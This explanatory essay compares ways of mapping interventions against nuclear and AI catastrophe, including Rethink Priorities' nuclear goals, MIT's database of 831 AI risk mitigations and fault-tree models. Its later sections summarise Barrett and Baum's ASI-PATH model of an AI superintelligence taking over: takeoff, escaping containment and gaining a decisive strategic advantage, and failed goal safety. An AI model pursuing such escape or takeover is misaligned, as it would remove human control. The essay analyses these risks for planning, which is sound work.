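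The ratings are less helpful on whether a goal might do harm. Aird and Aldred warn that well-meant nuclear measures are unusually likely to backfire because of deterrence. If a measure limits the damage that a nuclear war would do, for example, leaders may fear war less and take more risks. They also say that it is often very uncertain whether progress on a goal would raise or lower the risk. Yet they rated every goal they assessed as a reduction. One of these goals, "increasing or decreasing the accuracy of nuclear weapons", is rated a "moderate reduction", although the table doesn't indicate which direction would help. A separate column for the chance of harm would have put the warning beside the goals it applies to.

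Many goals serve several purposes, and the paper generally lists each one only in the first place where it fits. Reducing accidents therefore appears under escalation from conventional war, and the heading on accidental detonations contains just two goals, both about the size of arsenals.

### Why the map stops after the first category

Aird did some initial research and wrote an outline in 2021 before running out of time and moving to other topics. He and Aldred finished a rough version in 2022, mostly written before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and published it rather than let it disappear. Aird had worked from the top of the outline downwards, so the later items are less thoroughly researched. Three cells of the table contain only a note that time had run out, and the other three categories remained rough notes.

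They published only the prevention category, although they tentatively believed that extra effort would do more good in any of the other three. Prevention is a natural place to start when a map follows a war through time, but it meant they spent their hours on the category they considered least promising. A brief pass through all four categories before filling in any of them would have avoided this.

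Their ranking rests mostly on reasoning that they hadn't written up, though for some of it they refer readers to Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom* (2023). Founders Pledge, which advises donors, divides interventions by whether they act before or after the first use of a nuclear weapon. It argues that donors should care most about the largest wars, since an all-out war that killed a billion people would be 10,000 times as deadly as a terrorist attack that killed 100,000. It also argues that because the world has so little experience of nuclear war, donors can't tell which interventions work, and so should fund a range of them, including measures that still help if prevention fails.

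Founders Pledge searched a database of grants and estimated that at most one-thirtieth of philanthropic funding on nuclear issues goes to work on what happens after first use, even counting doubtful cases. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, said he would be surprised if the share were that high.

A thirtyfold gap in spending would mean a thirtyfold gap in the value of an extra dollar if both kinds of work started out equally useful and that value were inversely proportional to the money already spent, but these assumptions may not hold. Founders Pledge accepts that neglect alone is no reason to fund something, and considers whether funders have good reasons to stay away. Any nuclear war might escalate to the limit, which would make attempts to contain it futile, or planning to contain one might make it look winnable. Founders Pledge replies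 that nobody knows whether containment is possible, and that accidents happen whatever people plan. This reply supports research on escalation more than it supports building shelters. In a later guide for donors, Founders Pledge still favours limiting the damage after first use, especially by controlling escalation and ending the war early.

Sarah Weiler, who studied nuclear risk on a research fellowship in Cambridge, had taken the opposite view in *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* (2022). She argued that preventing nuclear war of any kind should take priority over preventing or preparing for the worst kinds.

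The published quarter of the Rethink Priorities map cannot settle this dispute because it covers only prevention. A funder who mistook it for the whole map would put all their money into the category that Aird and Aldred ranked last. Its list of goals is still useful for finding goals one hadn't thought of and for seeing what else a favourite project might affect. Aird and Aldred also recommend it as a source of research tasks for junior researchers, since assessing a listed goal takes no rare insight. But a goal's absence from the list means little, because they aimed to be fairly comprehensive and admit that they fell short.

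### Disagreeing about goals before interventions

Aird thought that the confusion began at a higher level than intermediate goals. In *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk* (2022), which he drafted in about three hours, he wrote that people in effective altruism were unsure what their nuclear work was for, let alone which policies to pursue. Those who had worked on the subject often disagreed about its aims or overlooked plausible ones. Those who hadn't often fixed on one or a few aims, and didn't notice that different aims call for different work. He listed eight:

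| Kind of goal | Goals |
|---|---|
| Protecting the long-term future from nuclear weapons | Block direct paths to lasting harm, such as a nuclear winter that kills almost everyone; block indirect paths, such as a war that ruins relations between great powers |
| Helping other work | Give individuals skills and contacts; give the movement credibility and connections; produce knowledge that carries over to other risks; attract and keep members; correct the movement's own mistakes about nuclear war |
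| Protecting people in the near term | Reduce the harm that nuclear weapons do to them |

Aird gave the first row the highest priority, though he called his ranking unstable. The choice of goal affects which work seems worth doing. Someone worried about nuclear winter will care about the number of warheads, their explosive power and how densely populated the targets are. Someone worried about indirect harm will also care about ten explosions in cities, or 400 at missile silos, because either could upset world politics. If the aim is to train people who will later work on AI, cybersecurity work might train them as well as nuclear risk work does, or better. Someone concerned with the near term will give less weight to very unlikely, very large wars, because they see harm as roughly proportional to the number of deaths. People with different goals can therefore disagree about whether to fund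 emergency food research even if they agree on all the facts about it.

Choosing a goal doesn't always settle which outcomes would serve it. One reviewer of Aird's list thought that even a limited nuclear exchange between China and the United States would make cooperation on AI very hard. Aird was less sure, since both the League of Nations and the United Nations followed terrible wars. He thought there was more than a 20% chance that two months of research would lead him to expect more cooperation after such an exchange.

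Five of the eight goals are about benefits to other work. Aird suspected that people who already found nuclear risk interesting would overrate these benefits and forget to compare it with other fields in which people could train. The list also reflects one movement's outlook. Founders Pledge points out that some funders see disarmament as an end in itself, or want to correct past and present injustices. Neither aim is among the eight, and these funders have no reason to change their plans because of a low estimate of extinction risk.

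### Prevention, response and resilience

For people whose goal is to avoid human extinction, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), offer a way to compare work at different stages. They describe three layers of defence:

- Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to happen at all.
- Response makes a catastrophe less likely to grow into a severe global one. This includes work done in advance to limit the damage.
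- Resilience makes a severe global catastrophe less likely to end in extinction.

These layers roughly match the first three categories of the Rethink Priorities review. The fourth has no matching layer. Its nearest equivalent is work on what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call risk factors, such as bad global governance, which weaken defences against many dangers at once.

A danger causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers (engineers would draw this with an AND gate). Let *c* be the probability that it causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe causes extinction. Each of the last two assumes that the step before it has happened. The probability of extinction is then

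*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Halving any one factor halves *p*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should ask which factor they can halve the most times with their resources, rather than compare reductions in percentage points.

Aird and Aldred put the chance of nuclear conflict at about 1% a year, or about 25% by 2050. They thought the yearly figure was probably between 0.3% and 3%, which would make the total between 8% and 57%. Suppose that such a conflict has a 20% chance of becoming a global catastrophe, and that a global catastrophe has a 1% chance of causing extinction. These last two figures and the costs in the table are invented.

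| Action | Nuclear war | Global catastrophe | Extinction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 0.05% | – |
| Halve *c* (prevention) | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0.025% | $15 billion |
| Halve *g* (response) | 25% | 2.5% | 0.025% | $4 billion |
| Halve *e* (resilience) | 25% | 5% | 0.025% | $1 billion |

All three actions reduce the risk of extinction by the same amount. Resilience is the best choice for that goal because lowering *e* by half a percentage point achieves as much as lowering *c* by 12.5 points. But the last row has as many nuclear wars and global catastrophes as the first, so it is a much worse choice for someone who mainly wants to protect people in the near term.

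The best allocation also depends on the budget. If each further halving of a factor costs five times as much as the one before, a planner with 10 billion dollars should halve *e* twice and *g* once, and spend nothing on prevention. With 25 billion, the planner can halve *c* as well. This fits the paper's conclusion that a large budget should support all three layers, because the cheap improvements in each one run out. A small budget may do more good if it is spent on only one or two layers.

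A factor close to 100% is often a poor target. For example, when a large asteroid hits the Earth, people have almost no chance to act before the damage becomes global, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food instead.

The paper also sorts dangers by how they get through each layer, and its two nuclear examples need different remedies. In one, a faulty warning system leads a state to launch its weapons, and humanity dies out in the nuclear winter. In the other, a conventional war escalates, civilisation collapses and never recovers, and the survivors die in a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided. Better warning systems and emergency food would help in the first case, while the second calls for diplomacy and for preserving the skills needed to rebuild. Both wars spread through what the paper calls leverage, meaning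 a few people can set off enormous damage through a system built to concentrate power. Blocking a single step in that system could prevent most of the damage.

Planners who want to use the formula for nuclear war know least about *e*. The literature review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) concludes that it is unclear how plausible nuclear war is as a cause of extinction. Resilience is hard to assess even for a single country. *No Place to Hide* compared places across different global catastrophes and found that nowhere is resilient against every kind. Australia did well against the widest range, but even it would need continued trade and international cooperation.

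### Goals that act at several stages

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between layers are blurred and that one activity may help at several stages, though they think most activities help mainly at one. Nuclear policy has many exceptions. Aird and Aldred list hotlines between nuclear powers as a way to prevent nuclear war, while Founders Pledge counts them among measures for limiting or ending one. Founders Pledge places missile defence among measures that act after first use, whereas Aird and Aldred make it a goal to prevent its reckless or unilateral deployment. Both positions make sense, since a missile shield could save cities during a war but could also frighten an opponent into striking before the shield is ready.

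Arms reduction can affect all three factors. With fewer weapons, fewer could go off by accident, the largest possible war is smaller, and less smoke from burning cities means a milder winter. But smaller arsenals may also deter less. Suppose a treaty raises *c*, the chance of nuclear war, from 25% to 30%, but lowers *g* from 20% to 12% and *e* from 1% to 0.75%. The chance of extinction then falls from 0.05% to 0.027%, a drop of 46%. A planner who classified the treaty as prevention and checked only *c* would reject it.

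The formula handles this case well as long as the planner estimates all three factors, rather than halving one and assuming the others stay fixed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they left interactions between layers out of their analysis. This is a large omission for nuclear weapons, because deterrence links the expected harm of a war to the chance that somebody starts it.

Changing one factor can also change the other for a purely statistical reason. Suppose that the 25% chance of nuclear war consists of 20 percentage points for regional wars, which never become global catastrophes, and 5 for great-power wars, which always do. A campaign that removes 12.5 points of regional war halves *c*. But great-power wars then make up 40% of the remaining chance of war, so *g* doubles from 20% to 40% and the chance of extinction doesn't change. Halving *c* halves the risk of extinction only if the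 wars prevented are as dangerous, on average, as the ones that remain.

Much of the disagreement between Weiler and Founders Pledge depends on how often small nuclear wars would escalate. If great-power nuclear wars usually begin with a small first strike that then escalates, preventing every first use is an excellent defence against extinction. If most small nuclear wars would stay small, preventing them would still save a great many lives but would hardly affect the risk of extinction. There have been no nuclear exchanges from which to estimate the rate of escalation.

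### Missing specialist knowledge

Weiler also complained that the overviews by Aird and others in effective altruism, though helpful, engaged too little with the established literature on nuclear weapons and the mainstream debate. She conceded that this literature is hard to use. She saw little agreement in it about the main risks, even less about how to reduce them, and no obvious place for a newcomer to start. She tried sorting non-profit organisations by their approach, but the four resulting types seemed shallow to her, and she turned to a list of questions instead.

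Aird and Aldred did not reply to her directly. They call their work rushed and say they drew on earlier overviews by the funder Open Philanthropy and by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security organisation. The full version of their review also contains many long quotations from existing work, but without commentary. This answers only part of the criticism, because it is harder to decide which specialists are right than to quote them.

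The gap matters most where specialists disagree about whether a policy helps or harms. Founders Pledge reports that scholars dispute whether a no-first-use policy would be desirable. Aird and Aldred mention that allies of the state making the pledge might suffer conventional attacks, but they still rate such pledges as slightly reducing risk. A funder would learn more from a short account of that dispute than from the rating.

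## MIT's database of 831 measures against AI risk

Aird and Aldred wrote their list of nuclear goals from an outline and a few earlier overviews, and then ran out of time. A more formal way to fill a map is to take every entry from other people's publications and record its source. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) did this for AI in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*. They collected 831 proposed measures from 13 documents and sorted them into a taxonomy with four categories and 23 subcategories.

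Most of the team works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or the University of Queensland. The team first released the database in July 2025 with the MIT AI Risk Initiative's report *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025). Their December paper has the same entries and counts.

The database covers AI risks of every size, not only existential ones. Saeri and colleagues define an AI risk as the possibility of an "unfortunate occurrence" arising from the development, deployment or use of AI. That could be anything from a chatbot giving a customer the wrong refund policy to human extinction. The database therefore includes both measures against carbon emissions and emergency shutdown procedures. The team calls its entries "mitigations", meaning interventions that make a risk less likely or less harmful.

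### Thirteen documents

The team chose documents it judged foundational and widely discussed, and did not run a systematic search. It started from documents it knew through earlier work, followed up their references, and looked for other publications by prominent people and organisations. It then screened the candidates informally and kept those with a structured list of measures. The 13 documents date from 2023 to 2025, are all in English, and come mostly from the US, the UK and the EU. They include government guidance, academic papers, surveys of experts, a scorecard of AI companies, and a California bill that the governor vetoed.

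Two government documents supply 45% of the database, with 203 entries from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and 170 from the British science ministry. The *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts helped to write, supplies only 26. Another 80 come from a document written to align with NIST's risk framework. Together with NIST's own entries, this means about a third of the database follows one agency's way of dividing up the subject.

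For each measure, the team recorded an identifier, a name and a description, copied word for word where the document allowed. Some of the 831 entries express much the same idea, although the paper calls them distinct. For example, "company risk culture" from one document and "safety-first culture" from another are separate entries. The same team's larger database of AI risks also separates equivalent concepts when they come from different frameworks, which *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) describes as "the cost of comprehensiveness". Listing them separately preserves each source's wording, but readers have to work out how many different measures there are.

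### Choosing what to sort by

The team clustered the measures from four documents and tried five structures to find suitable categories. To see how the structures differ, suppose that an AI company hires outside biologists to try to get an unreleased model to produce instructions for making a dangerous virus. This is a form of red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The placements of this measure below are illustrations.

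| Structure | Where the biologists' test goes | What a planner might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of risk management | Assessing the risk | The test can reveal a danger but can't remove it, so the plan also needs a remedy |
| Stage in the AI system's life | Testing, after training and before release | Someone could modify the model after release, when this test is over |
| Actor | The biologists do the test; the company commissions it | The company can refuse, unless a regulator has the power to insist |
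| Risk | Malicious use | Other measures address the same danger, such as removing hazardous knowledge from the model or checking customers' identities |
| Technical or socio-technical | Technical, because the target is the model | Whether managers act on the results is a question about people |

The team combined the second structure (system lifecycle) with the fifth (technical versus socio-technical) because elements of these two fit the largest share of measures. In the finished taxonomy, the biologists' test falls under "testing and auditing", in a category for operational processes.

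The July report gives three aims for the taxonomy. It should group measures that similar people would carry out in similar ways or at a similar stage, make sense to engineers, policymakers and executives, and have room for as many measures as possible. The team admits that the last aim made the taxonomy less coherent. These aims are sensible for a company that needs to divide safety work between its board, engineers and compliance staff, but less suited to choosing between measures. Someone who wants to prevent an engineered pandemic needs all the measures against that danger in one place, and this taxonomy spreads them across several categories.

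Sorting by risk would have been difficult because the documents often don't specify which risk a measure addresses. Seven of the 13 documents link measures to risks explicitly, two do so only through the wording of the measures, and four don't link them at all. Saeri and colleagues call matching measures to risks "a critical next step".

A printed chart needs one main arrangement, but a database can label each entry under all five structures so that readers can sort by whichever they need. Labelling all 831 entries this way would take 4,155 judgements, and many would be guesses because the source is vague. For work on existential risk, it would be sensible to start with the labels for risk and actor, which Turchin's chart lacked.

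### Four categories and 16 leftovers

Once it had an initial taxonomy, the team classified the measures extracted so far and looked for any that didn't fit. It changed the categories to include them, then tried the new version on another document. It did this three times before classifying everything else. If each round added one document, the team used seven of the 13 to develop the categories.

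| Category | Examples | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | Risk committees on company boards; protection for whistleblowers | 248 (30%) |
| Technical and security | Guarding models against theft; training models to follow human values | 101 (12%) |
| Operational process | Audits; releasing a model in stages; emergency shutdown | 295 (36%) |
| Transparency and accountability | Publishing risk assessments; reporting incidents; letting users appeal | 171 (21%) |
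| Unclassified | Avoiding hype; safety culture | 16 (2%) |

The taxonomy therefore covers 815 of the 831 entries, or 98%. This high share is unsurprising, because the team had adjusted the categories to fit the entries and had made some of them very broad. Two of the 23 subcategories, "risk management" and "testing and auditing", hold 252 entries, or 30% of the total.

The 16 leftovers give a better idea of the taxonomy's limits. Some are ordinary quality assurance, such as building infrastructure that can scale. Others describe a condition, such as a good safety culture, which is hard to express as a separate action. Several are attempts to influence or support people outside the company:

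- governments setting up institutes to study AI risks
- companies telling policymakers about potential catastrophes
- companies supporting outside safety researchers

These are familiar kinds of work on existential risk. Connecting experts with policymakers was one of only three interventions in the biosecurity list that MichaelA and colleagues used, but MIT's taxonomy has no category for the closest AI equivalent.

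Not every leftover measure reveals a gap in the taxonomy. For example, designing models to be too expensive to modify for malicious purposes seems to fit reasonably well in the existing subcategory "model safety engineering".

### One word for several measures

Saeri and colleagues found that documents use "red teaming" for measures that differ in who carries them out, what those people do, and how this reduces risk. For example, a hospital's own staff might try to make its chatbot give false medical advice six months after patients began using it. This is also red teaming, but it differs from the biologists' test in who does it, which danger it addresses, and when in the system's life it takes place. Both tests go under "testing and auditing", so two documents that recommend red teaming may be recommending very different measures.

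The testing and auditing subcategory also overlaps with others. Outside testers need access to the model, and model access has its own subcategory. Their findings may form part of a risk assessment, which counts as risk management. In July, the team was considering whether to divide testing and auditing by stage, by evaluator, or by what is evaluated. The first two options would bring back distinctions from structures the team had already tried.

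"Risk management" caused similar trouble. All 13 documents mention it, and its 125 entries range from reviewing an AI company's safety framework to updating the checks an organisation makes before buying an AI system. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that organisations could do almost anything that identifies or reduces a risk and call it risk management. Even experts may be unsure what the term covers. In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, one of the 13 documents, 26% of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, more than for any other practice.

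### Why the counts are not a ranking

The number of entries in a subcategory depends partly on how finely the documents divide their advice, so a subcategory with more entries isn't necessarily more popular. "Data governance", which covers how companies collect and use data, has 57 entries and whistleblower protection has ten, but each appears in seven of the 13 documents.

The counts also depend on where the team drew the boundaries between categories. Dividing risk management into five subcategories would remove it from the top of the table without changing any of the measures. Turchin's estimates had the same weakness, since the total chance of success depended on how he divided the plans.

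Model alignment, which means getting AI systems to follow human values and intentions, has only nine entries, about 1% of the database, and appears in five documents. The July report highlights this low count because of alignment's "fundamental importance" for catastrophic and existential risks. A planner who ranked the 23 subcategories by count would put alignment third from the bottom.

The counts also don't measure effectiveness. Authors might recommend a measure because it has worked, because companies will accept it, or because an earlier document recommended it. The taxonomy doesn't cover how well measures work, what they cost or how they interact. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, in its guide for AI assistants that use its data, asks them to separate mitigation actions from evidence of effectiveness. As a separate step, some researchers have asked experts to rate listed options.

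### Language models as readers

The team had planned to rely heavily on language models to extract and classify measures, and asked Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and OpenAI's o3 to extract the relevant ones from documents. Partway through, the researchers found that the models sometimes missed measures and occasionally merged several into one or invented measures that weren't in the document. They then went back through the documents to check that the database was complete and contained nothing spurious.

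A reader can catch an invented entry by looking for it in the source, but finding a missed one requires rereading the whole document, which removes most of the time saved. Missed entries are also the worse problem for mapping, because a planner can discard a bad option later but can't consider one that was never listed.

Models were more useful for classification. They suggested a subcategory for each measure and gave a reason, and a researcher accepted or changed the suggestion. Saeri and colleagues attribute this partly to people reviewing every classification. They don't report how often each kind of error occurred, and the models date from the first half of 2025, so their experience is weak evidence about newer models.

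Since then, some of the same researchers have used a model to classify documents on a larger scale. With CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents about AI governance. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents. By April 2026 the total was over 1,000, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). Classification differs from extraction because the model applies existing categories to documents the researchers have already found.

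### Comparing the taxonomy with real incidents

All the measures in MIT's database come from documents about what people should do. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at what people did after something went wrong. It draws on 9,705 news articles from three collections of AI incidents, one of them run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

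The researchers used a language model, GPT-5-mini, for most of the work. It read each article and listed any measures reported in it, under instructions not to infer anything. It found measures in 6,893 articles (one passage of the paper gives 6,902). The model then drafted categories from these measures in batches. The researchers compared the drafts with MIT's taxonomy by hand and grouped whatever didn't match.

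They added two subcategories to MIT's existing categories, one for investigating incidents and one for training and supporting people. They also created four new categories with a total of seven subcategories.

| New category | Examples | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive actions | Removing a feature; halting a launch in one country | The company |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | Lawsuits; prosecutions; fines; new laws | Courts, police, regulators and legislators |
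| Financial, economic and market controls | Compensation; taxes; bans on buying a product | Companies, governments and customers |
| Avoidance and denial | Denying responsibility; refusing to remove content | The company |

Finally, GPT-5-mini labelled the measures from each article with up to five of the 32 subcategories. Of the 23,994 labels it assigned, 9,629 belonged to the nine new subcategories. Popchanovska and colleagues describe this as a 67% expansion of the original taxonomy, which is the number of new labels divided by the 14,365 labels in the original subcategories. The new subcategories account for 40% of all labels, a more useful figure for judging how much MIT's taxonomy had missed.

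Even 40% overstates the gap. MIT's taxonomy already covers emergency shutdowns, restrictions on what a model can do, and remedies for users, so some of the responses counted as new could have gone there. "Avoidance and denial" doesn't meet MIT's definition of a mitigation, and Popchanovska and colleagues themselves describe it as a way to limit liability rather than to reduce the harm. It is reasonable to include it in a taxonomy of how companies respond to incidents, but a planner who wants to reduce risk should leave it out.

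The legal category is a more convincing addition. MIT's 23 subcategories mostly describe what an organisation can do about its own AI systems, and none is for courts or the police, so someone using them to look for options could easily overlook lawsuits.

### What news reports leave out

News reports show what happened in public, and often what a company wanted the public to believe. One article in the study was about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids. The model extracted some concrete actions from it, such as removing more than 50 channels, but also YouTube's apology and its statement that it acts quickly when it finds inappropriate content. The statement may be true, but neither it nor the apology is evidence that children saw fewer disturbing videos.

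The articles also give a biased sample of measures. Journalists can easily report a lawsuit or a withdrawn product, but a change to how a company trains its models may never become public. A measure that prevents an incident usually produces no story. About 29% of the articles mentioned no measures, but a company may have acted after the journalist finished writing. Because the study pools three collections, an incident in all of them could be counted three times.

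The checks on the model's work were limited. The researchers reviewed 300 randomly selected classifications and adjusted the prompt until they were satisfied, judging accuracy by whether they agreed with one another about a label. They don't give an error rate. The share of labels in each category varied by only 1–3% between prompts, but a model can make the same mistake with every prompt. The extraction step needed at least as much checking as the labels, given the MIT team's trouble with invented and missing entries.

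The study records responses, both good and bad. Despite its title, it doesn't measure which of them work. To do that, it would have to compare what happened after different responses, for instance whether a chatbot caused less harm after a fine than after a voluntary fix.

Existential risk adds a further difficulty, because courts can't compensate anyone after human extinction. Every incident in the three collections left people alive to report it and, in many cases, to seek damages. The prospect of a lawsuit might still make a company more careful beforehand, but we can learn little about that effect from how often people sue after small failures.

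### Lists made from other lists

A list compiled from published proposals reflects the interests of the people who wrote them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their 13 source documents mostly address organisations that develop or deploy the most advanced AI, with less attention to regulators, buyers, users and affected communities. A measure may therefore be missing because it isn't a company's job rather than because it is unpromising. This helps to explain why the list leaves out courts. The taxonomy also has no subcategory for agreements between countries, although international control was the first of Turchin's main plans.

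Adding more documents of the same kind would not necessarily help, because the people who write them read one another's work. For example, Ian Eisenberg, head of AI at the AI governance company Credo AI, was the lead author of one of the 13 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page quotes him saying that the taxonomy informed how Credo AI organised its own controls. This suggests that people find the taxonomy useful, but if a future review included Credo AI's newer list, some of the agreement between the list and the taxonomy would be due to the taxonomy's own influence.

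The incident study found gaps because it used news reports rather than company documents. News reports are good at revealing court action and customer complaints, while company documents are better on precautions that get little publicity. A planner can therefore learn more from combining two different kinds of source than from doubling the size of one.

The MIT team planned to follow its quick review with a systematic one, using academic literature, other reports and expert consultation, and then to revise the taxonomy. As of August 2026, the resources listed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative included no revision. The initiative's page for the database, *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, calls the database "living" but still gives its contents as 831 measures from 13 frameworks and describes the taxonomy as a draft. The team has regularly updated its database of risks over the same period.

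*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a tool that connects some of the data, letting people look up a type of risk and see related incidents and governance documents together. Michaels was still "exploring" a systematic mapping from risks to measures. Until it exists, a reader who wants to know which of the 831 measures might prevent an AI takeover has to go through them and decide.

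## Fault trees and causal diagrams: showing where an intervention acts

A planner worried about an AI takeover could work backward from that outcome instead of reading through MIT's 831 measures. The planner would ask what has to happen before the takeover, what has to happen before that, and who could prevent each step. Engineers draw the answers as a fault tree. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the method was first used on a large scale in a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety.

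A fault tree starts with the outcome that the planner wants to avoid, called the top event. The events or conditions that could cause it appear below it, and each of these has its own causes below it in turn. Logic gates join the layers. An AND gate means that the upper event happens only if all the causes directly below it occur, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

An influence diagram uses arrows to show what affects what. Some of its nodes are uncertain events, and others are decisions. A planner who adds decision nodes to a fault tree can see both what would have to go wrong and where each intervention might change it.

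### A small tree with numbers

Suppose the top event is an outbreak of an engineered virus within ten years. The figures here are invented. There is a 50% chance that a laboratory makes the virus. If one does, there is a 20% chance of an accidental leak, a 10% chance that a member of staff releases it, and a 2% chance that outsiders steal and release it.

An AND gate multiplies probabilities. An outbreak caused by a leak requires both the virus and the leak, so its probability is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. For an OR gate with independent causes, the planner takes one minus the chance that none occurs, as with Turchin's plans. Once the virus exists, the chance of at least one release is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.98), or 29.4%. Multiplying this by the 50% chance that the virus exists gives a 14.7% chance of an outbreak.

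| Intervention | Virus exists | Leak | Staff release | Theft | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 10% | 2% | 14.7% |
| Halve theft | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% | 14.4% |
| Halve leaks | 50% | 10% | 10% | 2% | 10.3% |
| Halve the chance that anyone makes the virus | 25% | 20% | 10% | 2% | 7.4% |

Better locks that halve the risk of theft hardly change the total risk. An agreement between laboratories that halves the chance of anyone making the virus halves the total risk, because every route depends on someone making it. The locks and the agreement would look equally good on a list that gave only each intervention's effect on its own target.

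A planner can find such shared causes without numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* defines a minimal cut set as the smallest combination of failures that causes the top event, and treats these sets as critical targets to prioritize. This tree has three minimal cut sets, each of which combines the virus with one other event: a leak, a staff release, or a theft.

### Six conditions for an AI catastrophe

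Barrett and Baum (2016), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, combined fault trees and causal diagrams in a model called ASI-PATH. Their article, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, appeared in a journal in 2017. It gives IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as its example of recent AI progress, so the model is best read as a record of how some researchers pictured the danger at that time.

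The danger was a superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, that takes control from humanity. It would begin as a "seed AI" that improves its own hardware or software and produces ever more intelligent successors, a process known as takeoff. A catastrophe requires six conditions, joined by AND gates:

- superintelligence through a takeoff is possible
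- somebody creates a seed AI
- containment fails, and the AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for enough power to dominate the world
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals

Preventing any one of the six would prevent this kind of catastrophe. Barrett and Baum attached five interventions to the layers below them.

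| Intervention | What it involves | Where its arrows lead |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards | Committees that stop or redirect risky projects | Each route to a seed AI; building a superintelligence with no containment |
| Human enhancement | Brain–computer interfaces, for example, so that people can keep up with AI | Three kinds of slow takeoff |
| AI confinement | Restrictions built into the AI, such as letting it only answer questions | A superintelligence escaping its containment |
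| AI enforcement | AIs that stop other AIs from gaining power | A superintelligence escaping its containment |
| Encouraging safety research | Funding, open platforms and norms of responsibility | 30 ways that attempts to make the AI's goals safe could fail |

The 30 failures come from combining three approaches to safe goals, five kinds of failure (such as a mistaken theory or a coding error) and two periods, before and during takeoff.

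Three of the six conditions have no intervention attached. One is whether superintelligence is possible, which nobody can change. Another is whether the AI is deterred, and Bostrom's argument that nobody could deter an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would explain that gap. The third is whether the AI corrects its own goals, which a designer might be able to make more likely. Barrett and Baum meant their arrows only as illustrations, so a condition without an arrow doesn't prove that nothing can be done. It is still easier to interpret than a blank cell in Turchin's grid, because the reader knows which event an intervention would have to prevent.

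The lower layers also help a planner see when an intervention covers only part of a condition. A seed AI could be a new design, a complete emulation of a human brain, or something else. Emulation requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation, so a ban on scanning whole brains would block emulation but not the other routes to a seed AI.

Review boards have a separate arrow to each route because they may work better on some routes than others. Barrett and Baum suggest that boards might be effective against AI modelled partly on the brain, which could require large dedicated projects, and less effective against AI that emerges from existing networks such as the internet.

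An arrow doesn't indicate whether the influence is good or bad. Barrett and Baum warn in the text that enhanced humans might build an unsafe superintelligence, but the arrows from human enhancement lead only to slow takeoff. They also cite researchers who expect an earlier seed AI to take off more slowly, because it would have less advanced hardware and programming languages. A review board that delayed the seed AI could therefore make a fast takeoff more likely, leaving people no time to intervene.

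### When nobody knows which gate to draw

Barrett and Baum listed four kinds of measure that developers could build into an AI before takeoff: safe goals, stable goals, openness to training during takeoff, and anything else. They were unsure what it takes to give an AI safe goals, so they labelled the gate that combines failures of these measures "AND/OR?". It should be an AND gate if any one measure is enough, because all four would have to fail for the attempt to fail, and an OR gate if all four are necessary, because a single failure would be enough.

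Suppose that each measure has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. The attempt then fails 6% of the time with an AND gate and 94% of the time with an OR gate. The choice of gate affects the result more than any plausible correction to the 50% would. Barrett and Baum suggest calculating every version and perhaps giving each a probability. Weighting the two versions equally gives an average failure rate of 50%, which fairly summarizes the planner's ignorance but is far from the rate under either gate.

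Their section on containment shows how easy it is to choose the wrong gate. In one sentence, containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence. The next sentence joins the same two failures with *and*. Only "and" fits their definition, because a superintelligence that took off but stayed contained would have no decisive strategic advantage. If each failure has an independent 50% chance, the probability that containment fails is 75% with "or" but 25% with "and".

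*Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (Barrett and Baum 2017), a companion chapter, explains how to decide whether such a question is worth researching, using the expected value of perfect information. This is the expected gain from knowing the answer before making a decision. Suppose one grant would cut the risk by 4 percentage points under an AND gate and by nothing under an OR gate, while another would cut it by 1.5 points in either case. If the two gates are equally likely, the first grant is better, with an average cut of 2 points. A funder who already knew the gate would choose the right grant each time and average 2.75 points. Research on the question is therefore worth at most 0.75 points, and less if it might not settle the question.

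### Finding where two experts disagree

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) used the six conditions to compare Bostrom's views with those of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Because AND gates join the conditions, the probability of catastrophe is the product of six probabilities. Baum and his colleagues set three of these to 1 and matched the other three to points on which the two men disagree.

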